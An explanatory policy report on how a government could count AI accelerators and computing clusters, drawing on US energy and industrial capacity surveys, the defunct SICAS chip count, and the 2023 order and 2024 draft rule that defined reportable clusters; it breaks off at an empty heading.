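# Building a reliable government census of AI computing capacity

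## What a census of AI computing capacity would count

A census of AI computing capacity would be a government count of the specialized hardware that companies use to train and run AI models. It would record how much of that hardware a country has, where it is, who controls it and how much of it works. The closest project in the United States is a data center survey that the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, proposed on November 27, 2026. The survey is about energy use, and the agency did not describe it as a count of chips.

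The basic unit to count is the AI accelerator, a chip that performs the huge numbers of multiplications and additions in an AI model, many of them at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for computer graphics. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has the Trainium. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025.

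An accelerator needs other hardware to do useful work, so it is installed in a server, a computer that also contains ordinary processors, memory and network connections. A server often holds eight accelerators. Cables and switches connect servers so that thousands of accelerators can work on one job. Servers connected this closely form a cluster, though legal definitions of the word differ. A data center is the building that houses the servers, along with its power supply, cooling and backup generators.

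An accelerator can have a different owner, operator and tenant, each of whom could truthfully report it in a census. Some companies own and operate their own data centers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* explains. Others rent space in a colocation center, where a third party supplies the building and customers may bring their own machines. Cloud companies rent out remote use of computers.

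### Four units for one site

A census can measure a site by its number of chips, arithmetic operations per second (OP/s), H100-equivalents or megawatts. A chip count is the easiest to check against invoices, but it treats a 2020 chip and a 2025 chip alike. OP/s accounts for differences in speed, but a chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it handles, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. H100-equivalents are a more intuitive version of OP/s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates them by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplying by the number of chips. Megawatts measure electrical load and are the unit that utilities and builders use.

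A hypothetical site that holds only H100s draws 100 megawatts (MW) from the grid at full load. Converting this figure to the other units requires three assumptions.

1. The whole site draws twice the rated power of its accelerators, the rough ratio that Epoch AI gives, because servers, networks and cooling also use electricity. That leaves 50 MW for the accelerators.
2. Each H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. Dividing 50 million watts by 700 gives about 71,000 chips, which are by definition 71,000 H100-equivalents.
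3. Each H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The site's peak is then about 1.4 × 10²⁰ OP/s, or half that on 16-bit numbers.

Putting a different chip in the same building changes every figure except the megawatts. The table repeats the calculation using each chip's rated power and H100-equivalents from the data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

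| Accelerator filling the 100 MW site | Rated power per chip | Chips | H100-equivalents | Peak 8-bit OP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (made for the Chinese market) | 400 W | 125,000 | 19,000 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Nvidia A100 | 400 W | 125,000 | 39,000 | 7.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 71,000 | 71,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| AMD MI300X | 750 W | 67,000 | 88,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Google TPU v6e | 380 W | 132,000 | 122,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |

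A power figure alone therefore leaves this site's computing capacity uncertain by a factor of more than six, even with the overhead fixed, and in practice the overhead is not fixed. Engineers express part of it as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of all the power a data center uses to the power its computing equipment uses. Suppose the operator of the H100 site had used "100 MW" to mean the IT design capacity, which is the load of the computing equipment only, and the site's PUE is 1.3. The whole site would then draw 130 MW and, under the first assumption, hold about 93,000 H100s, about 30 percent more than if 100 MW were the whole site's draw.

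A total can also mislead if it omits the numerical precision. The EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, an online reference page, equates 4 million H100-equivalents with 4 × 10²¹ operations per second. That works out to 10¹⁵ per chip, which is the 16-bit figure, but the page does not give the precision. A reader who compared this total with an 8-bit one would be off by a factor of two.

A more serious limitation of peak OP/s is that it leaves out how fast chips can reach memory and pass data to each other, which also affects how fast they can run a finished model (inference). *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) combines both with raw operations in a new index. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Both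 figures are valid. An agency that asks operators for the model and number of their chips can calculate OP/s, H100-equivalents or an index like Li's itself, and can recalculate when analysts settle on a better unit, which it could not do from a total in OP/s alone.

### Installed, working and in use

Suppose the operator of the invented site has bought all 71,000 H100s. On the day of the count, 15,000 are still in crates because the second power line is late. Of the 56,000 in racks, 2,000 have failed or are waiting for a network part. The remaining 54,000 work, and over the month they spend 60 percent of their time on jobs. The site's accelerator count has at least three defensible values: 71,000 delivered, 56,000 installed and 54,000 working. Use is a separate quantity, measured as a rate over time, and it can rise or fall by half while the hardware stays the same.

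The number of chips delivered can differ from the number online or in use. Epoch AI tries to track chips at delivery, and warns that they may take additional time to come online. It also makes no explicit allowance for chips that owners have retired, reasoning that the stock is so young that retirements matter little. The Congressional Research Service cites a test in which eight GPUs training a large model averaged 93 percent utilization over eight hours. It would be a mistake to apply that figure, from one machine on one task, to a national stock of chips, many of which run only when customers send requests.

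### Ways to count, and ways to get it wrong

A census is an attempt to collect data from every unit in a defined population. A sample survey collects data from some units and uses them to estimate totals for the whole population. A register is a continuously updated list to which operators must report changes, like the ones most countries keep for motor vehicles. All three depend on a frame, the list of units the agency works from, because the agency can't send a form to a unit it hasn't listed.

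Sampling works best when the members of a population are similar, and AI sites are not. If five of a country's 100 sites held 80 percent of its capacity, a random sample of 20 sites would miss all five about one time in three, and the agency would then publish roughly a fifth of the true total. Statisticians deal with this by surveying every large unit and sampling only the small ones, but they need to know beforehand which units are large.

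Even a full census can go wrong in several ways. An agency that built its list from commercial data center companies would miss universities and cryptocurrency miners that had switched to AI. Some operators may ignore the form or leave the chip question blank. The agency must estimate their missing figures, because adding up only the forms returned would count them as zero. Other operators may give wrong answers, either by lying or by misunderstanding numerical precision or the meaning of "100 MW". Chips can also be counted twice when their owner, operator and tenant are different organizations. If a cloud company and the AI developer renting its chips both report the same 20,000 chips, the total will be 20,000 too high.

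The fifth error is old data, and it is unusually severe here. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If a country's stock grew at that pace, a perfect count published six months after it was taken would cover about 55 percent of the capacity that existed on publication day.

Some of these errors lower the total and double counting raises it, so they can cancel out. Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents, the census frame misses a quarter of them, and owners and tenants both report another quarter, which is then counted twice. The published total would be correct, but every regional figure and the list of who holds what could still be wrong. Whether that matters depends on what the government wanted the total for.

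### What governments want the figure for

Grid planners need to know how much electricity data centers use and where. US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of national consumption, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is an average load of about 20 gigawatts. Some projections have the share reaching 12 percent by 2028. A 100 MW site needs about as much power as 80,000 households, and a utility has to know which substation will carry that load and in what year. A census could meet this need by counting present and planned megawatts at each site, since the model of the chips hardly matters to the utility.

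Officials who set industrial policy need to know how their country's computing capacity compares with that of other countries. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, and that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips. A census could establish whether those countries have any that are not publicly known. National or regional totals are enough for these comparisons if every country uses the same unit and the same date. Officials would also want data on projects planned or under construction, since the paper estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW US data center more than $500 million over its life.

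Export control officers need much more detailed data. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A national total would do little to narrow that range, because a diverted shipment of a few thousand chips would be too small to notice there. To find diverted chips, officers need to know which buyer received each chip and whether the buyer still has it.

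To oversee the largest AI developers, a regulator needs a census that names the users of computing capacity and ideally records what they use it for. World or national totals reveal little about a single developer such as OpenAI, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A list of owners is not enough either, because developers can rent capacity. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. Developers have begun to accept the need for information about use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers the split of its computing power among activities as one of three public measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

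The four purposes also differ in how they affect the companies that respond. Planners and industrial policy officials can work from aggregates, which is statistical use. Export controls and oversight involve acting on an identified company's census return, which is regulatory use.

### The objection from algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress raises doubt about whether computing capacity is worth measuring. It consists of improvements in methods and data that let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4 that such progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders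 had typically overestimated the number.

The invented site shows how small that number has become. If its 71,000 H100s ran 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 40 days. Over 100 days, 29,000 of them would be enough, at a site of about 40 MW. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because such plans assume that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to be dangerous, and there are more of these clusters as the requirement falls. The objection seems to me correct when applied to inferring a country's AI capability from its chip count.

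The count could still be useful. In a reply under the same post, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, so the strongest may have used more computation. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods have since cut the requirement threefold. On those figures, a developer starting today would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it, and more to match its successor. The argument holds even if these guesses are wrong, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for any given capability, but at any given time a developer with more chips can still achieve greater capability.

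Some algorithms are more useful to developers with more chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which a method saves about a tenth of the computation at 10²⁰ operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

Researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes the work of AI systems. In this model, doubling the computing power for experiments with labor held constant speeds up progress by about 37 percent. The exponents are one modeler's choice, though Tadepalli says the main result does not depend on the specific equation. Kaplan describes compute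 as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Compute is also far easier to count than ideas such as new training methods, which can spread by email. Accelerators are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading ones, and the heads of most major AI companies have publicly said they want more than they can get.

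The objection therefore applies to some purposes much more than others. It makes no difference to a grid planner, who has to supply the 100 MW whatever the algorithms are, but it changes which sites matter to overseers of AI developers. If methods improved threefold again, a 100-day run equivalent to one of 10²⁶ operations today would need fewer than 10,000 H100s and about 13 MW, and a census that left out sites of that size would miss the run.

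## How governments measure the capacity of power plants and factories

Whatever size cutoff a government picks for a census of computing capacity, some sites will fall below it. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) has had to pick one for power plants. Its inventory of electric generators is a useful model for counting AI hardware because operators list large, expensive machines in it one by one, with their location, owner and condition. They do so on an annual form, the EIA-860, and some also file a monthly update, the EIA-860M. (A separate form, the EIA-861, covers electricity sales.)

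### An inventory of generators

EIA requires a report on every power plant with a combined nameplate capacity of at least 1 megawatt, if the plant can draw power from the grid or deliver power to it. Nameplate capacity is the maximum output that the manufacturer states. A data center drawing 1 MW could run about 700 H100s, by the same conversion as for the 100 MW site. A compute census with this cutoff would easily include a 13 MW site.

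When several companies own a plant jointly, only the operator files a report, and it lists the owners on a separate schedule. Each plant is therefore counted once in the national total.

EIA treats all the generators at one location as a single plant. A location is normally one contiguous piece of property, even if a public road runs through it. A university with generators on several nearby pieces of land reports one plant, and operators of wind and solar farms may define a plant by its phases of construction. Operators report each generator in a plant separately, including any under 1 MW. For wind and solar, a "generator" can be a group of similar turbines or panels, because listing every panel would be impractical. Batteries count as generators too.

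Each generator has a permanent identifier. When an operator replaces a generator, it marks the old one as retired, gives the date, and enters the new one under a new identifier, because EIA does not allow operators to reuse identifiers. An analyst can therefore tell a plant that added a 100 MW turbine from one that replaced a 100 MW turbine with another of the same size.

Operators also report the status of every existing generator as of December 31: operating, on standby, out of service but due back within the next calendar year, out of service for longer, or retired. They list planned generators up to ten years ahead for coal and nuclear plants and five years ahead for everything else. They file in January and February, and should email EIA as soon as practical if they later add, retire or rerate a generator, or decide to.

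The monthly form tracks new generators due to start within 12 months and changes to existing ones due within a month. EIA (2025) estimated that about 7,500 respondents would file the annual form and 508 the monthly one, and proposed expanding the lists for both so that it would not miss new generating units. EIA also collects an annual list of generators from the 63 balancing authorities, the organizations that match electricity supply to demand in each region. It can compare this list with the operators' reports.

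Operators report both nameplate and net capacity because the two have different uses. Nameplate capacity describes the machine and does not change with the weather. Net capacity is what the generator can send out after the plant has met its own needs, and operators report separate figures for summer and winter. A gas turbine produces less on a hot day because the air is thinner, so a grid planner who added up nameplate capacities to prepare for the August peak would overestimate the supply. Even if a generator has been out of service for a long time, operators estimate its net capacity from its past performance. EIA requires operators to explain any net summer capacity that exceeds the generator's nameplate capacity, and to send an image of the plate when they correct an old nameplate figure.

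### Asking factories what they could make

A factory has no nameplate capacity. How much it can produce depends on how many shifts people work, what they make and how often the machines stop, so the Census Bureau asks the people who run it. The Bureau does this through its Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization, which has two sponsors. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses the results to estimate industrial capacity, and the Defense Logistics Agency uses them to judge whether industry could meet demand in a national emergency, according to the Bureau's *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)*.

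Respondents to the Census Bureau's plant capacity survey report the market value of what the plant produced in the quarter, then estimate what it could have produced under two sets of conditions. The definitions come from *Instructions for the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization* (2015).

- **Full production capability** is the most that the plant could reasonably expect to make under normal conditions with the machinery in place. The respondent counts only equipment that is ready to run, allows for ordinary downtime and repairs, and keeps to a realistic work schedule. Labor, materials and utilities are assumed to be fully available.
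- **National emergency production** is the most that the plant could sustain for a year or more, running as close to 168 hours a week as possible. The respondent includes machines that need extensive reconditioning and may change what the plant makes.

Both answers are judgments. The Bureau tells respondents to consult the plant manager because company records may not contain the information. Respondents can also work backward from actual production. If a plant made $1.2 million of goods and they estimate that it ran at 80 percent of capacity, they can report a full capability of $1.5 million. Companies seem to find such questions harder than questions about sales. In Canada's monthly survey for May 2026, manufacturers' answers supplied 82.5 percent of the sales data but only 62.1 percent of the data on capacity utilization, and the agency estimated the rest, according to Statistics Canada's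 *Monthly Survey of Manufacturing* (2026).

The Census Bureau chooses plants from the Business Register, its master list of American businesses, which distinguishes a company from its establishments. An establishment is a single physical location where business takes place. A steelmaker with a head office and three mills is one company with four establishments, and only the mills belong in a survey of factories. The Bureau addresses each form to a plant, and a company with many plants reports only for those in the sample. If a company has sold or leased out a plant, it gives the date and the new owner's name and address so the Bureau can keep track of the plant.

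The Census Bureau drew its 2020 sample of roughly 7,500 plants from a list of about 197,000 with at least five employees, according to its *Methodology*. Plants with larger shipments had a greater chance of selection. The Bureau includes some plants automatically and gives every other plant at least a 2 percent chance, so that no plant in the sample represents more than 50. Each year it adds a sample of newly opened plants. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the First Quarter of 2026* (2026) describes a more exhaustive quarterly survey, which covers every large and medium-sized industrial firm above a set size and a sample of smaller ones, about 110,000 firms in all. A compute census could copy either design but would need a different measure of size, since a data center can hold thousands of chips, employ few people and ship nothing.

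The American survey is voluntary, and only 40 to 45 percent of plants respond. The Census Bureau sends letters and emails, then robocalls at about ten cents each. In *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization*, a filing with the Office of Management and Budget, the Bureau explains that it does not estimate the missing answers because it publishes only rates. A rate can still be correct when many plants don't respond. Suppose ten identical plants could each make $1 million of goods in a quarter and actually make $800,000. If four of them respond, the Bureau calculates a utilization rate of 80 percent, which is correct. Adding up the capacity of those four plants, however, would give $4 million instead of the true total of $10 million.

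A rate is accurate only if the plants that respond resemble those that do not. The Bureau has studied this possible bias and considered other ways to fill the gaps, but says it lacked the resources to research those methods.

### From answers to an index

The Federal Reserve takes output from other data and uses the survey only for the utilization rate. It divides an industry's production index by that rate, as the Fed's *Capacity and Capacity Utilization Methodology* explains. If production in December 2017 stands at 100 and plants report 80 percent utilization, the implied capacity is 100 / 0.8 = 125, or 125 percent of the base year's output. To reduce the effect of errors in any one year's survey, the Fed then regresses these implied figures on the industry's stock of equipment and the equipment's age, and takes its final estimates from the fitted values.

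The Federal Reserve uses the Census survey for a little under 75 percent of industrial capacity, or about 64 percent according to its *Capacity Utilization Explanatory Notes*. For most of the rest, including electric utilities, it has capacity figures in physical units, some from EIA.

The Fed also tries to keep its numbers comparable over time. Its main source used to be a private survey of large companies, which reported higher utilization than the Census Bureau's survey. Because the two surveys overlapped for 14 years, the Fed could measure the gap and adjust the newer figures to match. A rate of 85 percent should therefore mean about the same now as it did decades ago. When the Fed improves its method for estimating an industry's output, it recalculates the production index back to 1972, as the Federal Reserve (2026) said it would in its next revision.

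The Fed defines capacity as the greatest output that a plant can sustain, which can be lower than an engineer's maximum. Plants can exceed it for short periods. *Measuring the industrial sector at the Federal Reserve Board* (Decker, 2026) notes that because the definition assumes inputs are available, factories that ran short of parts after the pandemic had low utilization even though they could not have produced more at the time. A data center waiting for electricity would similarly have low utilization.

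In measuring how much energy factories use, EIA has had to trade off detail against frequency. Its detailed survey of manufacturers has more than 250 questions and has run every four years since 1988. In the Federal Register (2026), EIA proposed adding an annual survey of about 60 questions, citing a "rapidly evolving energy-intensive economic landscape". The new survey would collect only the data EIA needs to update its national energy model each year, and the longer survey would stay the same. EIA expected 4,500 respondents to spend just under two hours each on the new form. In May 2026 this was still a proposal, though EIA hoped to start collecting data that year.

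### Why the chip industry stopped counting

Chipmakers once ran their own count of manufacturing capacity, the Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS). Members reported how many silicon wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, their factories could process each week if they ran around the clock. SICAS converted the figures into 8-inch wafers, much as analysts now convert mixed AI chips into H100-equivalents. Capacity and use can move in opposite directions. SICAS (2009) reported that capacity fell 3.7 percent in the second quarter of 2009, while utilization rose from 56 to 77 percent as the industry came out of the financial crisis.

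The program was voluntary, and in 2011 it lost TSMC and UMC, the two largest companies that make chips to other firms' designs, along with the memory maker Nanya. EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012) gives TSMC's and UMC's reasons for leaving. TSMC regarded detailed capacity figures, such as those for each generation of chip technology, as trade secrets, though it continued to publish its overall utilization. UMC left because it would have been the only Taiwanese company of its kind in the survey. Its spokesman said the results "would have reflected a data pool of one".

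Bill McClean, a market analyst, estimated that the program's remaining members had about 57 percent of the world's capacity. Members had 88 percent in the 1990s and 70 percent just before the Taiwanese companies left, so more than half of the decline came before those departures. The program's executive committee ended the report in early 2012, according to EE Times' *SIA committed to data programs, says chief* (2012).

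Analysts tried to fill the gap with public data. Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) describes adding figures from TSMC's and UMC's financial reports back into the total. But by 2014, utilization calculated from the two companies' figures exceeded 100 percent in some quarters, which Design & Reuse's *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* (2014) attributes to possible differences in definitions and timing.

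The Census Bureau's survey continues with a response rate of 40 to 45 percent, while SICAS closed with 57 percent coverage. The survey can use the answers of thousands of other bakeries to represent a missing one, but SICAS had no similar company to represent TSMC. AI hardware is closer to the SICAS case because a few companies own much of it, so one refusal could ruin a voluntary census. A table with only two or three companies in a category could also reveal each one's capacity to the others. The chip industry's sales statistics faced this problem in 2004, when two companies held more than 90 percent of the market in one product category. The organizers merged that category with another, which kept both companies in the count but lost some detail. A government can also make the census compulsory and promise by law to keep the answers confidential.

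### One cluster, six capacities

The measures used for power plants and factories can give very different answers for the same AI cluster. Take an invented one with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers:

- Fifty servers, with 400 chips, have failed and are waiting for parts.
- The site can draw at most 12 MW.
- Each running chip, with its share of everything else, takes 1.5 kilowatts in July, when cooling needs the most power, and 1.3 kilowatts in January.
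- Maintenance and restarts normally take up 5 percent of running time.

Its nameplate capacity is simply 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ OP/s on 8-bit numbers.

Net capacity depends on the power limit. Twelve megawatts will run 8,000 chips in July and about 9,200 in January, assuming that the operator switches some chips off instead of running them all more slowly. The 400 failed chips do not reduce net capacity, because the site cannot power all of the 9,600 that work. An agency that subtracted 400 from 8,000 would deduct the same shortfall twice.

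Under the Census Bureau's definition of full production, a site's sustainable capacity depends on why its power is limited. Respondents must assume that utilities are fully available, so if the electricity company is rationing the site, they would ignore the limit and report 9,600 chips less 5 percent for downtime, or about 9,100. If the site's own transformer is too small, the limit applies because the transformer counts as part of the equipment in place, and the July figure is 8,000 less 5 percent, or 7,600. An emergency figure would include the failed servers, because someone could repair them. With downtime cut to 1 percent, it comes to 9,900.

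The last column of the table shows the cluster's utilization if it does as much work as 6,000 H100s running without a break.

| Measure of capacity | H100-equivalents | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate | 10,000 | 60% |
| Net, January | 9,200 | 65% |
| Net, July | 8,000 | 75% |
| Sustainable, with a limit set by the electricity company | 9,100 | 66% |
| Sustainable in July, with a limit set by the site's own transformer | 7,600 | 79% |
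| Emergency | 9,900 | 61% |

An operator could defend any of these figures, so an agency that asked only for "capacity" would get a mixture of them. It would need to ask for the model and number of chips, how many of them work, and what limits the power, and then calculate each measure the same way for every site.

### What carries over to AI hardware

Much of EIA's system would suit AI hardware. A census could require each site's operator to file a report and name the owners, give every site a permanent code, and record the status of hardware that is planned, idle or retired. It could also borrow EIA's rule for wind farms and list a batch of identical chips installed in the same month on one line instead of thousands. The cost to companies is modest. EIA estimates that all ten of its electricity surveys take respondents about 251,000 hours a year, worth $24 million, which is the price of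 800 accelerators at $30,000 each.

Unlike power plants, chips move. If a company sells 2,000 chips in November and the buyer installs them in February, both can truthfully leave them off a return for December 31. If the sale goes through before the end of the year, the seller has no suitable status to report and would probably mark the chips as retired. The buyer would enter them as new, and the national tables would show 2,000 chips scrapped and 2,000 added, even though the same chips had only moved. The chip census could adapt the Census Bureau's question about plants that have been sold and ask sellers for the date of each sale and the name of the buyer.

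The Federal Reserve's indirect method is harder to apply to AI computing capacity. The Fed already has monthly data on industrial output, but a government would need a comparable figure for all the operations its country's chips perform, which would be harder to collect than the number of chips. The method also relies on capacity changing slowly, since the Fed largely extrapolates the figure for the current year. US industrial capacity grew by 1.5 percent over 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026). Computing capacity that doubles every seven months more than triples in a year, so a small error in its assumed growth rate would soon become a large error in the total.

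EIA's timetable would be too slow for the same reason. EIA (2026) released early figures for the end of 2025 on June 9, 2026, and scheduled the final ones for September. Because computing capacity is growing so fast, early figures published on that schedule would cover about 59 percent of what existed on the day of publication, and final ones little more than 40 percent. Monthly updates from a few hundred respondents are enough for power plants because most plants do not change in a given month, whereas large AI sites might have changes to report every month. A short quarterly form and a longer annual one, modeled on EIA's manufacturing surveys, would probably work better.

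The census would also need to cover plans over a shorter period. EIA lists most planned generators up to five years ahead, but computing capacity would increase about 380-fold in that time at its present growth rate. Operators cannot say that far ahead which chips they will install, or even which chip models will exist. The 12-month limit on EIA's monthly form is more realistic for chips, though operators could report buildings and power connections further in advance.

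## How reporting rules have defined a computing cluster

EIA can treat everything on one piece of land as one power plant because each generator works on its own. AI accelerators work in groups, and cables can join groups in different buildings or cities, so a government counting clusters has to decide where each one ends. US officials have published two definitions, one in President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, and a different one in a rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. Neither has legal force as of December 2026, but testing them on examples shows which wording a census could reuse.

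### The order of October 2023

The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require a report from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster. Companies had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had, which is most of what a census would need. The Secretary was to set the technical definition and update it regularly. Until then an interim definition applied, which the Federal Register (2023) printed with the rest of the order. A cluster was a set of machines that met three conditions:

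1. They stood in a single data center.
2. Data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s (100 billion bits per second) connected them "transitively".
3. Their theoretical maximum capacity for training AI was 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second.

"Transitively" means that indirect links count. If a cable joins server A to server B and another joins B to C, all three belong to one cluster. Without this word, hardly any large site would qualify, because servers in a big cluster connect through layers of switches.

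AI chips can calculate with both integers, which are whole numbers, and floating-point numbers, which have a movable decimal point, as in scientific notation. The "theoretical maximum" is the rate a chip would reach if all its arithmetic circuits were busy all the time. Like a generator's nameplate capacity, it does not depend on actual use, so a shortage of electricity would not take a site below the reporting threshold.

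The definition was unclear in two places. The network speed could refer to each link or to all of a server's links together. For example, a server with 32 ports of 100 Gbit/s each has no link faster than 100 Gbit/s but can send 3,200 Gbit/s in total, and the order did not specify which figure counted. The order also did not specify numerical precision, as DatacenterDynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out.

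### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drafted a permanent rule that defined a large cluster as machines transitively connected by data center networking of over 300 Gbit/s (Federal Register, 2024). The cluster also had to have a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, "without sparsity". In a note, BIS counted one multiply-accumulate as two operations.

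Sparsity is a feature that lets a chip skip multiplications by zero. When enough of a model's numbers are zeros in the right pattern, an Nvidia chip can do up to twice as much useful work. Nvidia's data sheets give the doubled speed, but BIS wanted the speed without sparsity.

The basic step of AI arithmetic is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. BIS follows the industry's convention and counts this as two operations, although an engineer could reasonably count it as one because a chip does it in one go. Chipmakers' figures already use that convention, so the note mainly guards against a company doing its own count and getting half the usual number.

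The change from 100 to 300 Gbit/s would have excluded clusters with 200 Gbit/s links, which were common in Nvidia's A100 generation. But a cluster would need about 320,000 A100s to reach 10²⁰ OP/s at 16-bit precision, so the change probably affected nobody.

BIS also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center, so two sites in different states could form one cluster if a fast enough link joined them. However, the draft still referred to "data center networking", and a lawyer could argue that this term does not cover a fiber line between two cities.

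The draft would also have been less useful for a census than the order. The order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, but the draft covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Read literally, the draft would have required no report from a company that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect and planned no other. BIS's explanation of the draft suggests a broader reading, since it describes reports from companies that "have developed" large clusters.

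The draft also required BIS to send each company follow-up questions about training activities, ownership and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the results of safety tests, and other safety and security information. These topics were a minimum, so BIS could also have asked about the location and computing power of clusters, but the proposed regulation did not require it to.

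The draft's coverage depended more on nationality than on location. It covered US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and any individual in the United States. An American company would have had to report its clusters abroad, while a foreign company that ran a US site without a US subsidiary might not have had to report anything. A census of a country's computing capacity would need to start from the sites in that country.

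### A quarterly notice with a six-month view

Companies would have emailed notices to BIS four times a year, by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each notice would have covered activities planned for the six months after its due date. BIS would then have sent its questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one.

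Suppose a company decides in May to buy 120,000 H100s, which will arrive in September. It reports the plan in its July notice, and BIS has the details by about mid-August, before the first chip arrives. If the company instead decides in late July, the October notice comes too late to report a plan. The draft required notices from companies that engaged in such activities as well as those that planned to, and BIS explained that reports would cover what had happened during the quarter. But the paragraph on timing required companies to identify only the activities planned for the next six months. A census would need to ask explicitly for both planned and completed activities, because a quick purchase might otherwise never appear.

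Once a company had reported, it would have to file every quarter until it had affirmed seven times in a row that it had nothing to report. This makes the draft more like a register than a one-time census, and it would let BIS distinguish a company with nothing to report from one that had forgotten to file.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thought that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time, all of them well-funded technology firms. It named leading AI developers and cloud providers as the target in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). BIS put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if 15 companies filed.

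### The legal basis, and what became of it

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make sure that US industry can supply the national defense. Section 705 allows the government to demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of what an industry can produce. BIS argued that weapons makers and cybersecurity firms would need advanced AI models, so the government had to know which companies were developing them or had the hardware to do so. The bureau had already used this power on January 26, 2024, when it sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developers of such models.

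The act also makes the answers confidential unless the president finds that withholding them would harm the national defense. Companies that refused to answer could have faced civil and criminal penalties, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The institute thought a court challenge was unlikely and expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025 (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Another order that month required officials to review everything the government had done under the 2023 order (U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, notes).

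The proposed rule remained on the Commerce Department's regulatory agenda after the revocation, but it appears never to have been adopted. Months later, the spring 2025 agenda still listed it at the final rule stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). It is missing from a trade law firm's summary of the 2026 agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, but that summary covers only rules that affect international trade. The Code of Federal Regulations is better evidence. BIS wanted to add the rule as section 702.7, but in August 2026 *15 CFR Part 702* still ended at 702.6. The policy tracker AGORA, in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), also lists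 the rule as proposed and not enacted.

The survey power comes from section 705, not from the revoked order, and the Bureau of Industry and Security still cites that section when it makes companies answer other industry surveys. It says the forecasts it collects in one of them are for aggregate, statistical purposes. A future administration could probably survey AI hardware on the same basis, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act. Congress could also pass a law for this specific purpose. S.5054, a 2026 Senate bill, would impose disclosure requirements on data centers, according to the law firm King & Spalding in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

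### The threshold in chips

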